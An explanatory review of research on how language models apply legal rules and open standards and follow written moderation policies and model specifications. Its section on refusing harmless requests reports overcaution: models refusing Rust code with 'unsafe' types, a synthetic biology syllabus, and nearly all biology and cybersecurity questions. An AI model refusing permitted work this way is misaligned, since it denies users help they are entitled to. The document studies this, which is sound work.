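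In a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard, while some other models made mistakes. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but add that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it gives. If the judges were using their discretion to reach fairer results, though, it is odd that so many fell back on the place of the accident.

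GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can research and apply a technical doctrine. It is weaker evidence that it can apply open standards, because the question here had an answer clear enough to score, and a fair use dispute in which the four factors conflict often doesn't. The judges also worked without the clerks who would normally research such a question. The original study had been public for years, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data.

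### Law or justice

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments that used short case descriptions and collected about 50,000 decisions. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People gave some weight to both the legal rule and the justice of the outcome. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly.

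Suppose that a tenant files an appeal a day late because she was in the hospital, and that the law sets a deadline without exceptions. A model of this kind would reject the appeal under one instruction, however good her excuse, and accept it under the other without giving the deadline any weight. A judge might forgive one day but not six months. (The tenant is an invented example.)

Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less formalistic by telling them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, though the models remained far more rigid than people. The same kinds of prompt had failed on GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal, but Katz and Zamir had so many decisions that they could detect effects a smaller experiment would miss.

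A different line of experiments makes models look much less rigid. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models whether someone had broken an everyday rule when its text and its purpose conflicted. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers:

| Who comes in | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
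| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer with a noisy pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled customer with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A customer with a friend | No | No |

The researchers used four such rules. They asked 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. They ran each model 240 separate times. Text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model.

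An older version of the restaurant story, with a guide dog and a pet monkey, was already online, as were the other stories in its set, so a model might have memorized how people answer them. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set of new stories, including the one in the table, after the models' training had ended. The results held up. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories, and although nobody had planned this difference, all four models showed it too. In a later group of smaller and newer models, average ratings typically correlated with people's at about 0.91, and the lowest correlation under any wording of the instructions was 0.775.

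All three projects used GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot explain why it looks rigid in some and flexible in another, but differences between the questions probably can. The purpose of the dog ban helps to determine what the ban means, so a model can excuse the service dog and still be applying the rule. A war criminal's pleasant character has no bearing on what the law on war crimes means. On this reading, models can make exceptions that the rule supports but fail to make those based only on sympathy for the person being judged. They should then have less trouble with fair use than with a harsh deadline, because the fair use statute requires the judge to consider the purpose of the use and the harm it does.

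### Reasonable quantities

Patel and colleagues tested how people and language models apply reasonableness, the most common open standard in American law, without presenting a case. They asked for reasonable numbers in 25 situations, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering an apartment for repairs. About half of their 500 participants answered these questions, and the rest gave ideal numbers instead. Each of 26 models, released in 2024 or 2025 by six companies, answered every question twenty times.

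The researchers told the models to give a number without any reasoning, which may have disadvantaged models that do better when they reason first. The human participants hardly deliberated either, averaging less than seven minutes for the whole survey, or about 16 seconds a question. In the dog ban study, allowing more reasoning made no detectable difference for most models, though it moved the answers of GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 towards a rule's purpose.

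The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's. On 19 questions they were significantly higher or lower overall, but usually by a moderate amount. These are some of the larger and more interesting gaps between the medians:

| Question | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant in order to deport them | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
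| Minutes a traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may favor the government and corporations, but they stress that they did not design the questions to test this. A simpler explanation for the detention answers is that the models may have recalled the law, while people said what seemed fair to them. Federal law gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and generally requires it to detain the person in the meantime. The researchers think the models' training data is unlikely to contain answers to such questions, but this number is in a statute, and the instructions asked for a legally reasonable quantity. Recall would not explain the 5 percent for safety features,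 which no statute sets.

The same explanation fits the landlord example. Nearly all the models' answers were 24 hours, which California law presumes is reasonable notice. That answer is sensible, but other states leave the matter open, and people's answers varied much more.

The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. For the price of a permit to hold a demonstration in a park, a typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median, while most of the models' answers were exactly $50. The models' answers varied more on the detention question, where the typical distance from the median was 60 days for models and 8 for people. Since the figures pool 26 models, this could mean that different models consistently gave different numbers.

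Low variety in a model's answers to such questions does not by itself show that the model would apply a standard rigidly. A standard of reasonable notice exists so that a burst pipe and a routine inspection can be treated differently, but the question did not specify either situation. A model that always answers 24 hours to the bare question might answer "none" for the burst pipe. The experiment measures disagreement among people who all read the same words. A test of flexibility would have to change the facts and check whether the answers change accordingly.

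Asking for a single number doesn't fully explain the uniformity. In the dog ban study, Nunes and colleagues adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, to match the spread of people's ratings as closely as possible. The standard deviation of the ratings for a given story was still only about 0.6 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, compared with 1.16 for people. Some models gave some stories exactly the same rating every time.

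Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers were closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates, but the differences were small. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.70 with white respondents and 0.69 with the others.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, did change the facts of the stories he gave to models. He repeated three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using nearly 10,000 decisions simulated by language models. A model that sees two versions of a story side by side may guess which difference is supposed to matter, so Arbel showed each version in a session with no record of the others. This let him treat the sessions like separate participants and assign the versions at random.

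The models reproduced several patterns that one would not predict from a law textbook. Their judgments of negligence depended more on whether the person had done what others usually do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost. They judged that a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermined consent more than a lie about another fact that mattered more to the victim. They also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, as consumers do. But the models exaggerated some effects and understated others, and Arbel concludes that they are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters.

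### Advice that depends on the model

Pooling the answers of many models hides how much they can differ. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study that he and Matthew Krzus conducted at Filevine, a legal software company, on a classic question about contracts. Suppose a carpenter has promised a table to a customer who would lose $500 without it, and someone else offers the carpenter $800 more for it. She could break the contract, pay the customer $500 in damages and still be $300 better off. Some scholars see nothing wrong with this because nobody loses, while others think she should keep her promise anyway.

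Rizner and Krzus asked five AI systems whether to break a contract and collected 158,388 decisions. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100 percent of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. All the models correctly calculated the point at which a breach would pay, about $2,001 in the study's scenario, so arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. Rizner thinks the gap may come from different norms that developers built into the models.

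Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 recommended a breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 21 points. The instruction didn't consistently bring the models' recommendations closer together. A clause that fixed the damages in advance raised the rate by an average of 8.9 points across the models. Such clauses have a similar effect on people, who seem to treat a stated price as permission to breach.

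GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each gave nearly uniform advice, but they advised opposite things. The law therefore wouldn't necessarily become more predictable if everyone consulted a model, because a client's answer would depend on which model her lawyer used. Rizner suggests that companies could name a "model of record" in the contract, which would at least let both sides know in advance which model applies.

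The outcome may also depend on who argues the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that judges are bad at their job if they never change their minds or always agree with the better speaker. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and others decided the case after reading a selection of those arguments. If a model's ruling in the same case changes with which side has the stronger advocate, its decisions depend more on the advocates than on the law.

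Suttle and Lillis chose split appeals because on an easy question, a competent judge should reach the right answer whatever the advocates write. They found that models appear more or less persuadable depending on whether they are given arguments from one side or both. Much of the earlier research on persuading models used only one side, so it is a poor guide to how they would behave in court. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, whose earlier work supplied the American cases, had found that leading models gave unstable answers when asked the same hard legal question repeatedly, so the uniformity in the other experiments may not extend to the closest cases.

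### Comparison with actual judgments

Most of these studies compare models with experimental participants. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, compared them with courts in 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two bad ones. The rigid judgment applies the statute regardless of the circumstances, and the ungrounded one rests on the story of the case without proper legal support. A model reads the evidence, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, and then decides on the charge and the sentence. A formula measures which of the three judgments its outcome is closest to. On the 128 cases that Tu and colleagues used for the final test, the models' decisions came out as follows:

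| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |

The first three are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the rest are commercial. To show which way a model tends to miss, Tu and colleagues subtract its ungrounded misses from its rigid ones and divide by the total. GPT-5.6 gets (7 − 1) / 8 = 0.75, and Gemma gets (26 − 58) / 84 = −0.38. They conclude that commercial models fail by being too rigid and open-weight models by relying on unsupported grounds.

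That is true of the misses, but it could mislead someone who saw only the scores. GPT-5.6 was closest to the rigid judgment in 7 cases and Gemma in 26. The commercial models made no more rigid errors than the others. Their scores are positive because they made almost no ungrounded errors. GPT-5.6's score is very uncertain because it had only eight misses.

Tu and colleagues also improved the weak Qwen model without retraining it. They had it establish each element of the offense separately, then gave it notes on how courts had treated comparable circumstances. Its decisions were then closest to the court's in 109 cases, up from 70, and both kinds of error fell. When they removed the notes, the remaining errors shifted towards the rigid judgment. This suggests that some apparent formalism comes from a lack of information about what courts do.

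GPT-5.6 matched the court's exact sentence in 85 percent of cases, which seems suspiciously high because judges in most countries have wide discretion over sentences. All the cases had publicly released recordings or footage, so the model may have recognized some of them even though the researchers had changed the names.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) also found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. A consistent model can achieve this easily. If three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years, the average is 5, and their sentences differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A model that always gives 6 years differs from it by only 1. The result is useful if the average is close to the right sentence, but the judge who gave 2 years may have noticed something the others missed.

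Nobody appears to have published a substantial test of language models' verdicts on decided fair use cases. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ho, Colby and Fisher, 2025) comes closest. It describes a prototype that helps uploaders who have received a takedown notice. The prototype searches 209 fair use cases for precedents, then has a model analyze the dispute factor by factor. Searching only for similar wording tends to return cases that courts seldom cite, so the prototype also scores each case by how often other courts have cited it and how high its court ranks. Ho and colleagues tested the search on 20 complaints that no court had resolved, so they had no correct verdicts to compare with the model's.

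A proper test of how well a model judges fair use would be hard to design, because the outcomes of past cases, such as the photographer Lynn Goldsmith's win against Andy Warhol's foundation, are probably in its training data. Researchers could wait for new rulings, but courts issue few each year. They could also write new disputes and have a panel of copyright lawyers decide them, which would show how often a model's answers match the panel's and how often the lawyers agree with one another.

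### Whether strictness is a fault

University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a columnist who thought the war crimes experiment showed either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom." Posner and Saran favor the second reading. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength" because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad result. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote that "strength" passage approvingly. In their post, Posner and Saran doubt that strict application would be preferable in many kinds of case.

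Their main argument is that experienced judges are presumably better at judging than law students, and GPT-4o decided like the students, so its strictness is probably a limitation. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. But experience can teach bad habits as well as good judgment, and the 61 experienced judges in the car accident experiment did no better than chance.

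The war crimes experiment is also poor evidence that judges depart from rules wisely, because Spamann and Kloehn deliberately chose features of the defendant that were irrelevant to the legal question. A judge who is lenient with a likeable defendant and harsh with an unlikeable one for the same conduct has not corrected a bad rule. If a filter restored videos by charming uploaders and blocked the same videos from rude ones, people would call it biased. Strictness protects the unlikeable defendant and helps people predict what the law requires of them.

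Katz and Zamir found that models follow either the law or justice, depending on the instruction, and do not balance the two. This is the better evidence of a fault, because legislators often write strict rules on the assumption that a judge will soften them in the rare case where they are absurd. If a model applies such a rule without exception, the rule becomes harsher than legislators intended, even though its wording is the same. Someone could tell the model to be just instead, but then nobody could rely on the rule.

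Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training on what he calls the official story of law, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Judges write opinions as if the rules had settled the case, whatever actually influenced them. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's character influenced the judges' decisions, but their written reasons did not mention it. A model trained on such opinions would learn the stated reasons without the motives behind the decisions. This explanation is plausible, but it raises a problem for anyone who wants to train the formalism away, because the record mostly omits both the mercy judges practice and the prejudices they act on in the same way.

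Low variety in rulings also has a drawback in close cases. If judges disagree, lawyers can appeal, higher courts can compare the arguments, and the law may improve. If one model decides every such case the same way, it repeats any mistake everywhere, and the mistake looks like settled law. Posner said that in an evenly balanced case he would rather have a person flip the coin, "so we can argue about it." The losing party might prefer a decision that didn't depend on which judge she got, though.

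### Using models to interpret legal texts

Some lawyers would ask a model only what a word in a contract or statute means, as Newsom did in the trampoline case, rather than ask it for a verdict. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit even for this. They say the published experiments give brittle and often arbitrary results, and they question whether even a reliable answer would measure what a court needs to know.

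The trampoline example shows why better models would not solve the second problem. Suppose a model is asked a thousand times whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, and it always answers yes. That consistency may reflect how people use the word, or only how the model behaves. Even if it reflects how people use the word, a judge still has to decide whether the insurance policy is ambiguous, because American courts usually read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. In a summary on his blog, The Laboratorium, Grimmelmann calls this part of the argument jurisprudential. The usual justifications for relying on a model do not work for judging, because a court's interpretation must be legitimate as well as plausible.

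In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen argue that using a model highlights how many discretionary decisions it takes to infer a word's ordinary meaning. They are responding to the hope that models will reduce the role of judges' subjective choices. For instance, a judge has to pick a model and word the question, and Rizner and Krzus's results show how much the choice of model can matter.

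The evidence on whether models read as people do is mixed. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a paper by Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to test whether they could pass as an "ordinary reader." Her research indicated that they do not currently interpret texts as people do. The dog ban study found much closer agreement between models and people. Changing the instructions or reversing the rating scale altered the models' answers in that study, but text and purpose still affected them under every version. That stability is enough for a researcher studying what generally influences people, but a judge deciding what one disputed word means needs the answer itself to be stable, which is a much stricter requirement.

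Arbel proposes a modest role for models that avoids some of these objections. A judge would consult simulated reasonable people as she would a dictionary, to check her intuition about ordinary consumers, and would have to explain herself if she disagreed with them. This seems useful where a judge has missed something that most people care about. It helps less in a close case, where both sides usually know which facts matter but disagree about how much. Arbel's results suggest that models are less reliable at judging how much each fact matters.

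## Models that follow a written policy

Developers use written norms to direct language models in two ways. They can give a moderation model a policy along with each post and ask whether the post breaks it. They can also train a general assistant on a document of principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, so that it follows them in ordinary conversation. When either document contains an open standard, the model has to work out what the standard requires.

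Suppose a health forum bans "unsafe medical advice." A post telling diabetics to stop taking insulin breaks the policy, and a post recommending sunscreen doesn't. A harder case is a runner's post recommending 600 milligrams of ibuprofen before a marathon. That is more than American over-the-counter labels allow in one dose, but doctors often prescribe that much.

### Reading a policy with each post

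OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that can apply a forum's written policy without needing labeled posts. The forum supplies its policy and a post, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before labeling the post. The forum can change the policy by editing its text.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an item as right only if the model applied every policy correctly. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got 46.3 percent of items right, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5 and 32.5 percent for the general model from which OpenAI made it. The scoring rule makes these figures sound worse than they are. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, 46.3 percent would mean about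 86 percent accuracy on each.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reads the policy, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive. It therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version of the model assesses, so violations they miss may never reach that model. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented policy language, so a forum can't assume that it explains the decision in the forum's own terms.

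Longer policies cause more trouble. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked which rules of a policy each conversation broke. Every conversation came with three policies. The first had independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed the same kind of structure in invented terminology. The table shows how often a model found exactly the right set of broken rules:

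| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terminology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of rules | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Larger gpt-oss-safeguard | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| The same model, given one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5's drop from 54 to 35 percent is about what the extra rules alone would produce. A model that judges each rule correctly 96.2 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 rules right in 54 percent of cases and all 29 right in 33 percent. The extra rules cannot explain gpt-oss-safeguard's drop to 2 percent. Most of that drop disappeared when the researchers organized the relevant context for each rule in advance.

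Some of the mistakes resemble those of older classifiers. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. Models also applied exceptions because of a single phrase, though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. The reference labels were majority votes of three other models, and experts agreed with more than 90 percent of the sample they checked. Some apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. If 1 percent of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match all 16 labels in only about 85 percent of cases.

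In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged that 27 broke its policy. Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. Bluesky's own moderation system caught about 3 and wrongly flagged none. Whether Gemini did better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, though forum moderators worried about dangerous advice would probably prefer it.

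Newer specialized models are smaller, but it is unclear whether they are better. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that chooses which policies to reason about at length. It had an overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 90.3, within 0.2 points of the score for what appears to be the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. But Gemma 4, a general model without special moderation training, matched AdaGuard's score. Majumdar and colleagues also tested Shieldstral, a 2026 model from Mistral that accepts custom policies. It flagged 34 percent of the random Bluesky posts, while the general Mistral model they compared it with flagged under 10 percent.

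### Two wordings of the same policy

A policy's wording can affect a model's decisions even when the meaning stays the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each of 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform broke a policy on hate, self-harm or another subject. They tried several versions of the policy text. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one.

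Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had nearly the same average accuracy, at 78.9 and 79.0 percent, but produced different decisions on some of the same requests. A company that compared only the averages would miss that its choice of version affects which users' requests are blocked.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, 95 to 96 percent of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers supplied more or less of Bluesky's policy. The other 4 to 5 percent could still include many of the few posts that anyone would dispute.

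*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that policies given as prompts are too unstable to use without thorough testing and other safeguards. It also notes that a forum's policy is only one layer of a model's instructions. The model is supposed to follow the policy only where it agrees with the layers above, so the model may reject frank talk about drug doses even if the forum permits it.

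### From a principle to a trained assistant

An assistant trained on a document of principles learns from examples and grades that other models produce by reading the document. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original method, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Suppose that one principle tells the assistant to avoid unsafe medical advice. The training then runs as follows:

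1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a risky request, for example about taking large doses of ibuprofen for a sore knee.
2. A copy of the model criticizes the answer in light of a principle drawn at random.
3. The first model rewrites its answer. The second and third steps repeat several times, each time with a newly drawn principle.
4. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.
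5. The new model produces pairs of answers, and a judge model decides which answer in each pair better follows a randomly drawn principle.
6. Reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of answer that the judge prefers.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, is a more direct method. A model is given the relevant part of the specification and writes training examples, which a judge model with the same text grades. The developer then removes the text from the examples, so the model trained on them has to learn what the specification requires.

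The word "unsafe" is already vague when the developer writes it, and nothing makes the critic and the judge interpret it the same way. He et al. add that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether the randomly drawn principle applies to the conversation.

The final training step can also hide how uncertain the judge was. Suppose that the judge prefers a cautious answer about ibuprofen to a frank one 60 percent of the time. In a standard reward model, the cautious answer's reward is then higher by

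log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by e^(0.41/β). If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and β is 0.1, the cautious answer becomes about 57 times as likely as the frank one, and the assistant gives it 98 percent of the time. Real training rarely matches this result exactly, but a user who sees the same cautious answer every time could easily conclude that the principle was clear.

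### A stress test of model specifications

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests on which such documents give unclear guidance. They started with 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation, that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests that set the values in each pair against each other, including versions in which the user clearly favored one value. In one request, someone about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 percent on IT costs.

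Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for answers that strongly opposed a value, to 6, for answers that strongly favored it, and a model used the scale to score the answers. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values had the larger one. They counted disagreement as high at a cutoff of 1.5, the standard deviation when six models score 5 and six score 2.

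Of some 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced significant disagreement across most of the models. Every scenario contained a deliberate conflict, so these figures are of little use for estimating how often models disagree in ordinary use. The models also came from companies with different principles, so the disagreement could reflect differences between the companies' documents as well as vagueness within them.

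The five OpenAI models provide a better test because OpenAI publishes one Model Spec for all of them. Three judge models read the Model Spec and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five answers passed in 76.1 percent of a random sample of scenarios, and all five failed in 1.1 percent. In scenarios where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed, those figures were 17.9 percent and 5.1 percent.

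Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suspect a problem in the document when five models give different answers and all of them fail, since at least one should comply if compliance is possible. They found some contradictions when they read such cases. For example, under the Model Spec, the assistant should assume users have good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, and it can be hard to do both when a user requests risky information that has a legitimate research use. But they counted a verdict of "ambiguous" as a failure, so some of the link between failures and unclear principles is built into the measure. All five models could also fail on a very hard request even if the document were clear.

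The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48.1 percent of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent and o3 in 35.5 percent. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 percent. Together with their Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, these rates imply that chance alone would have produced about 52 percent agreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. The judge o3 found no violation because everything in the curriculum was correct. Claude 4 Sonnet, also acting as a judge, considered the omission a breach of the requirement to be factual. A developer who used o3 to grade training answers would therefore produce a somewhat different assistant than one who used Claude 4 Sonnet, even if both started from the same written requirement.

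### Redrafting principles as a legislator would

He and colleagues treat unclear principles as a problem lawyers already know. Legislatures and agencies redraft unclear laws, and courts use canons of interpretation, which are standard guidelines for reading a text. Judges may read a law narrowly, by its exact words, or broadly, by its purpose.

One study turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which the company has since replaced, into requirements for a single answer. Five open-weight models then judged real chatbot conversations against these requirements. For 20 of the principles, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," at least one dissented in over 85 percent. These shares can be high even when each judge seldom dissents. If each judge independently dissented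 13 percent of the time, about half of the conversations would have at least one dissent.

Without instructions on how to interpret the principles, the judges tended to read them broadly. This can be consistent with the formalism that language models showed in court cases, because a broad reading of a prohibition can be stricter than a narrow one. Telling all five judges to use the same canon usually reduced disagreement. The reduction was much larger for some principles than for others, and it doesn't show that the chosen canon is the right one.

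To redraft the principles, He and colleagues first simulated 12 interpreters by giving one model 12 different canons. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

when a share p of the interpreters finds that an answer complies. Entropy is 0 if all agree and 1 if they split six to six. An eight-to-four split gives 0.92. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced entropy on difficult conversations. One of their two methods also penalized large changes to the text. Here are two of the results on 5,000 new conversations:

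| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.27 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.03 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and reputation | 0.35 | Do not infringe on them | 0.10 |

The first revision probably works because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A literal reader might say that an answer about pancakes breaks the original requirement because it doesn't discourage torture, but everyone can agree that it doesn't promote torture. However, under the revision, an assistant asked directly about torture may stay neutral. Most of the seven people who compared the texts did not consider the change in meaning substantial.

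Agreement among interpreters, like agreement among labelers, doesn't show that a rule is good. He et al. acknowledge that their method makes judgments more consistent but doesn't guarantee that those judgments match the drafters' intent.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a false positive in which a language model refuses a request that its policy permits. Harmful compliance is a false negative in which the model helps with something it should have refused. An evaluator has to measure both, because a model could avoid harmful compliance entirely by refusing every request. OpenAI's evaluations hub uses two scores, the share of answers that are not unsafe and the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

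Many over-refusals come from treating a word as a proxy for harm. For example, a programmer may ask how to kill a process, which means stopping a program. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, contains such harmless questions alongside similarly worded harmful ones. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that larger models refused to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is a standard technical term. Smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless. In another case, Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, which the researchers attribute to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to that model.

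Recent models reportedly do much better on ordinary requests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, but also that the models' responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had become worse in some ways. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and still responded harmlessly to most harmful requests in single exchanges.

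Outside testers got different results on technical questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. In broader tests by the company Artificial Analysis, an older model had to take over on about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's "very low" describes other subjects. The same assistant may therefore answer a nurse's question about ibuprofen but refuse a student's question about viruses.

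The rate of harmful compliance depends just as much on the questions. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers on a standard set of requests about nonviolent wrongdoing. On a harder set that resembled real conversations, about 31 percent of its answers in the corresponding category were unsafe. So an over-refusal rate from easy questions and a compliance rate from hard ones cannot be compared, even for the same model.

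A developer can also vary the threshold from user to user. According to OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. This makes sense if flagged users are more likely than others to misuse the answer to the same question. But a harmless user flagged by mistake gets more refusals, and rewording the policy would not help.

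### Sharper rules for medical advice

The health forum could replace "unsafe medical advice" with a rule that no post may recommend more than the dose on the package. The runner's 600 milligrams would then break the policy. Like the 15-second limit in Germany's copyright act, the rule would be easy to apply and to follow. But the forum would have to remove a post in which a doctor explains a normal prescription, and it would have to allow a post that recommends the package dose to a person with kidney disease, for whom ibuprofen can be dangerous.

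The forum could add exceptions for prescriptions and kidney disease, and such detail usually seems to help. When Majumdar and colleagues added Bluesky's detailed rules to the brief definitions they gave models, the share of posts flagged roughly halved, and F1 scores rose by up to 25 percent. Palla and colleagues also found that fuller policies improved accuracy on average, though not evenly across subjects.

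Experts may not need to write the detail themselves. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a system search the web and draft moderation policies from a short description of a subject. Its policies worked better than bare definitions and rivaled experts' versions on several subjects. Forums can also start from existing policies, such as those for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

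But SafePyramid suggests that each exception is another rule a model can misapply. A model might apply the prescription exception to a post that begins "my doctor disagrees, but" just because it mentions a doctor.

### A library of decided cases

The forum could instead keep the vague clause and collect decisions on real posts. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. It applies a policy with four levels of risk for posts that stir up hostility between men and women. One model summarizes each new post and keeps its most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases and picks the most common label among those that are similar enough to the new post. If none is similar enough, a person decides.

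On the health forum, nine precedents might be similar enough to the runner's post. If six had been removed and three allowed, the system would remove the post. A moderator could see why by reading the nine cases, which is easier than finding out why a trained classifier gave a certain score.

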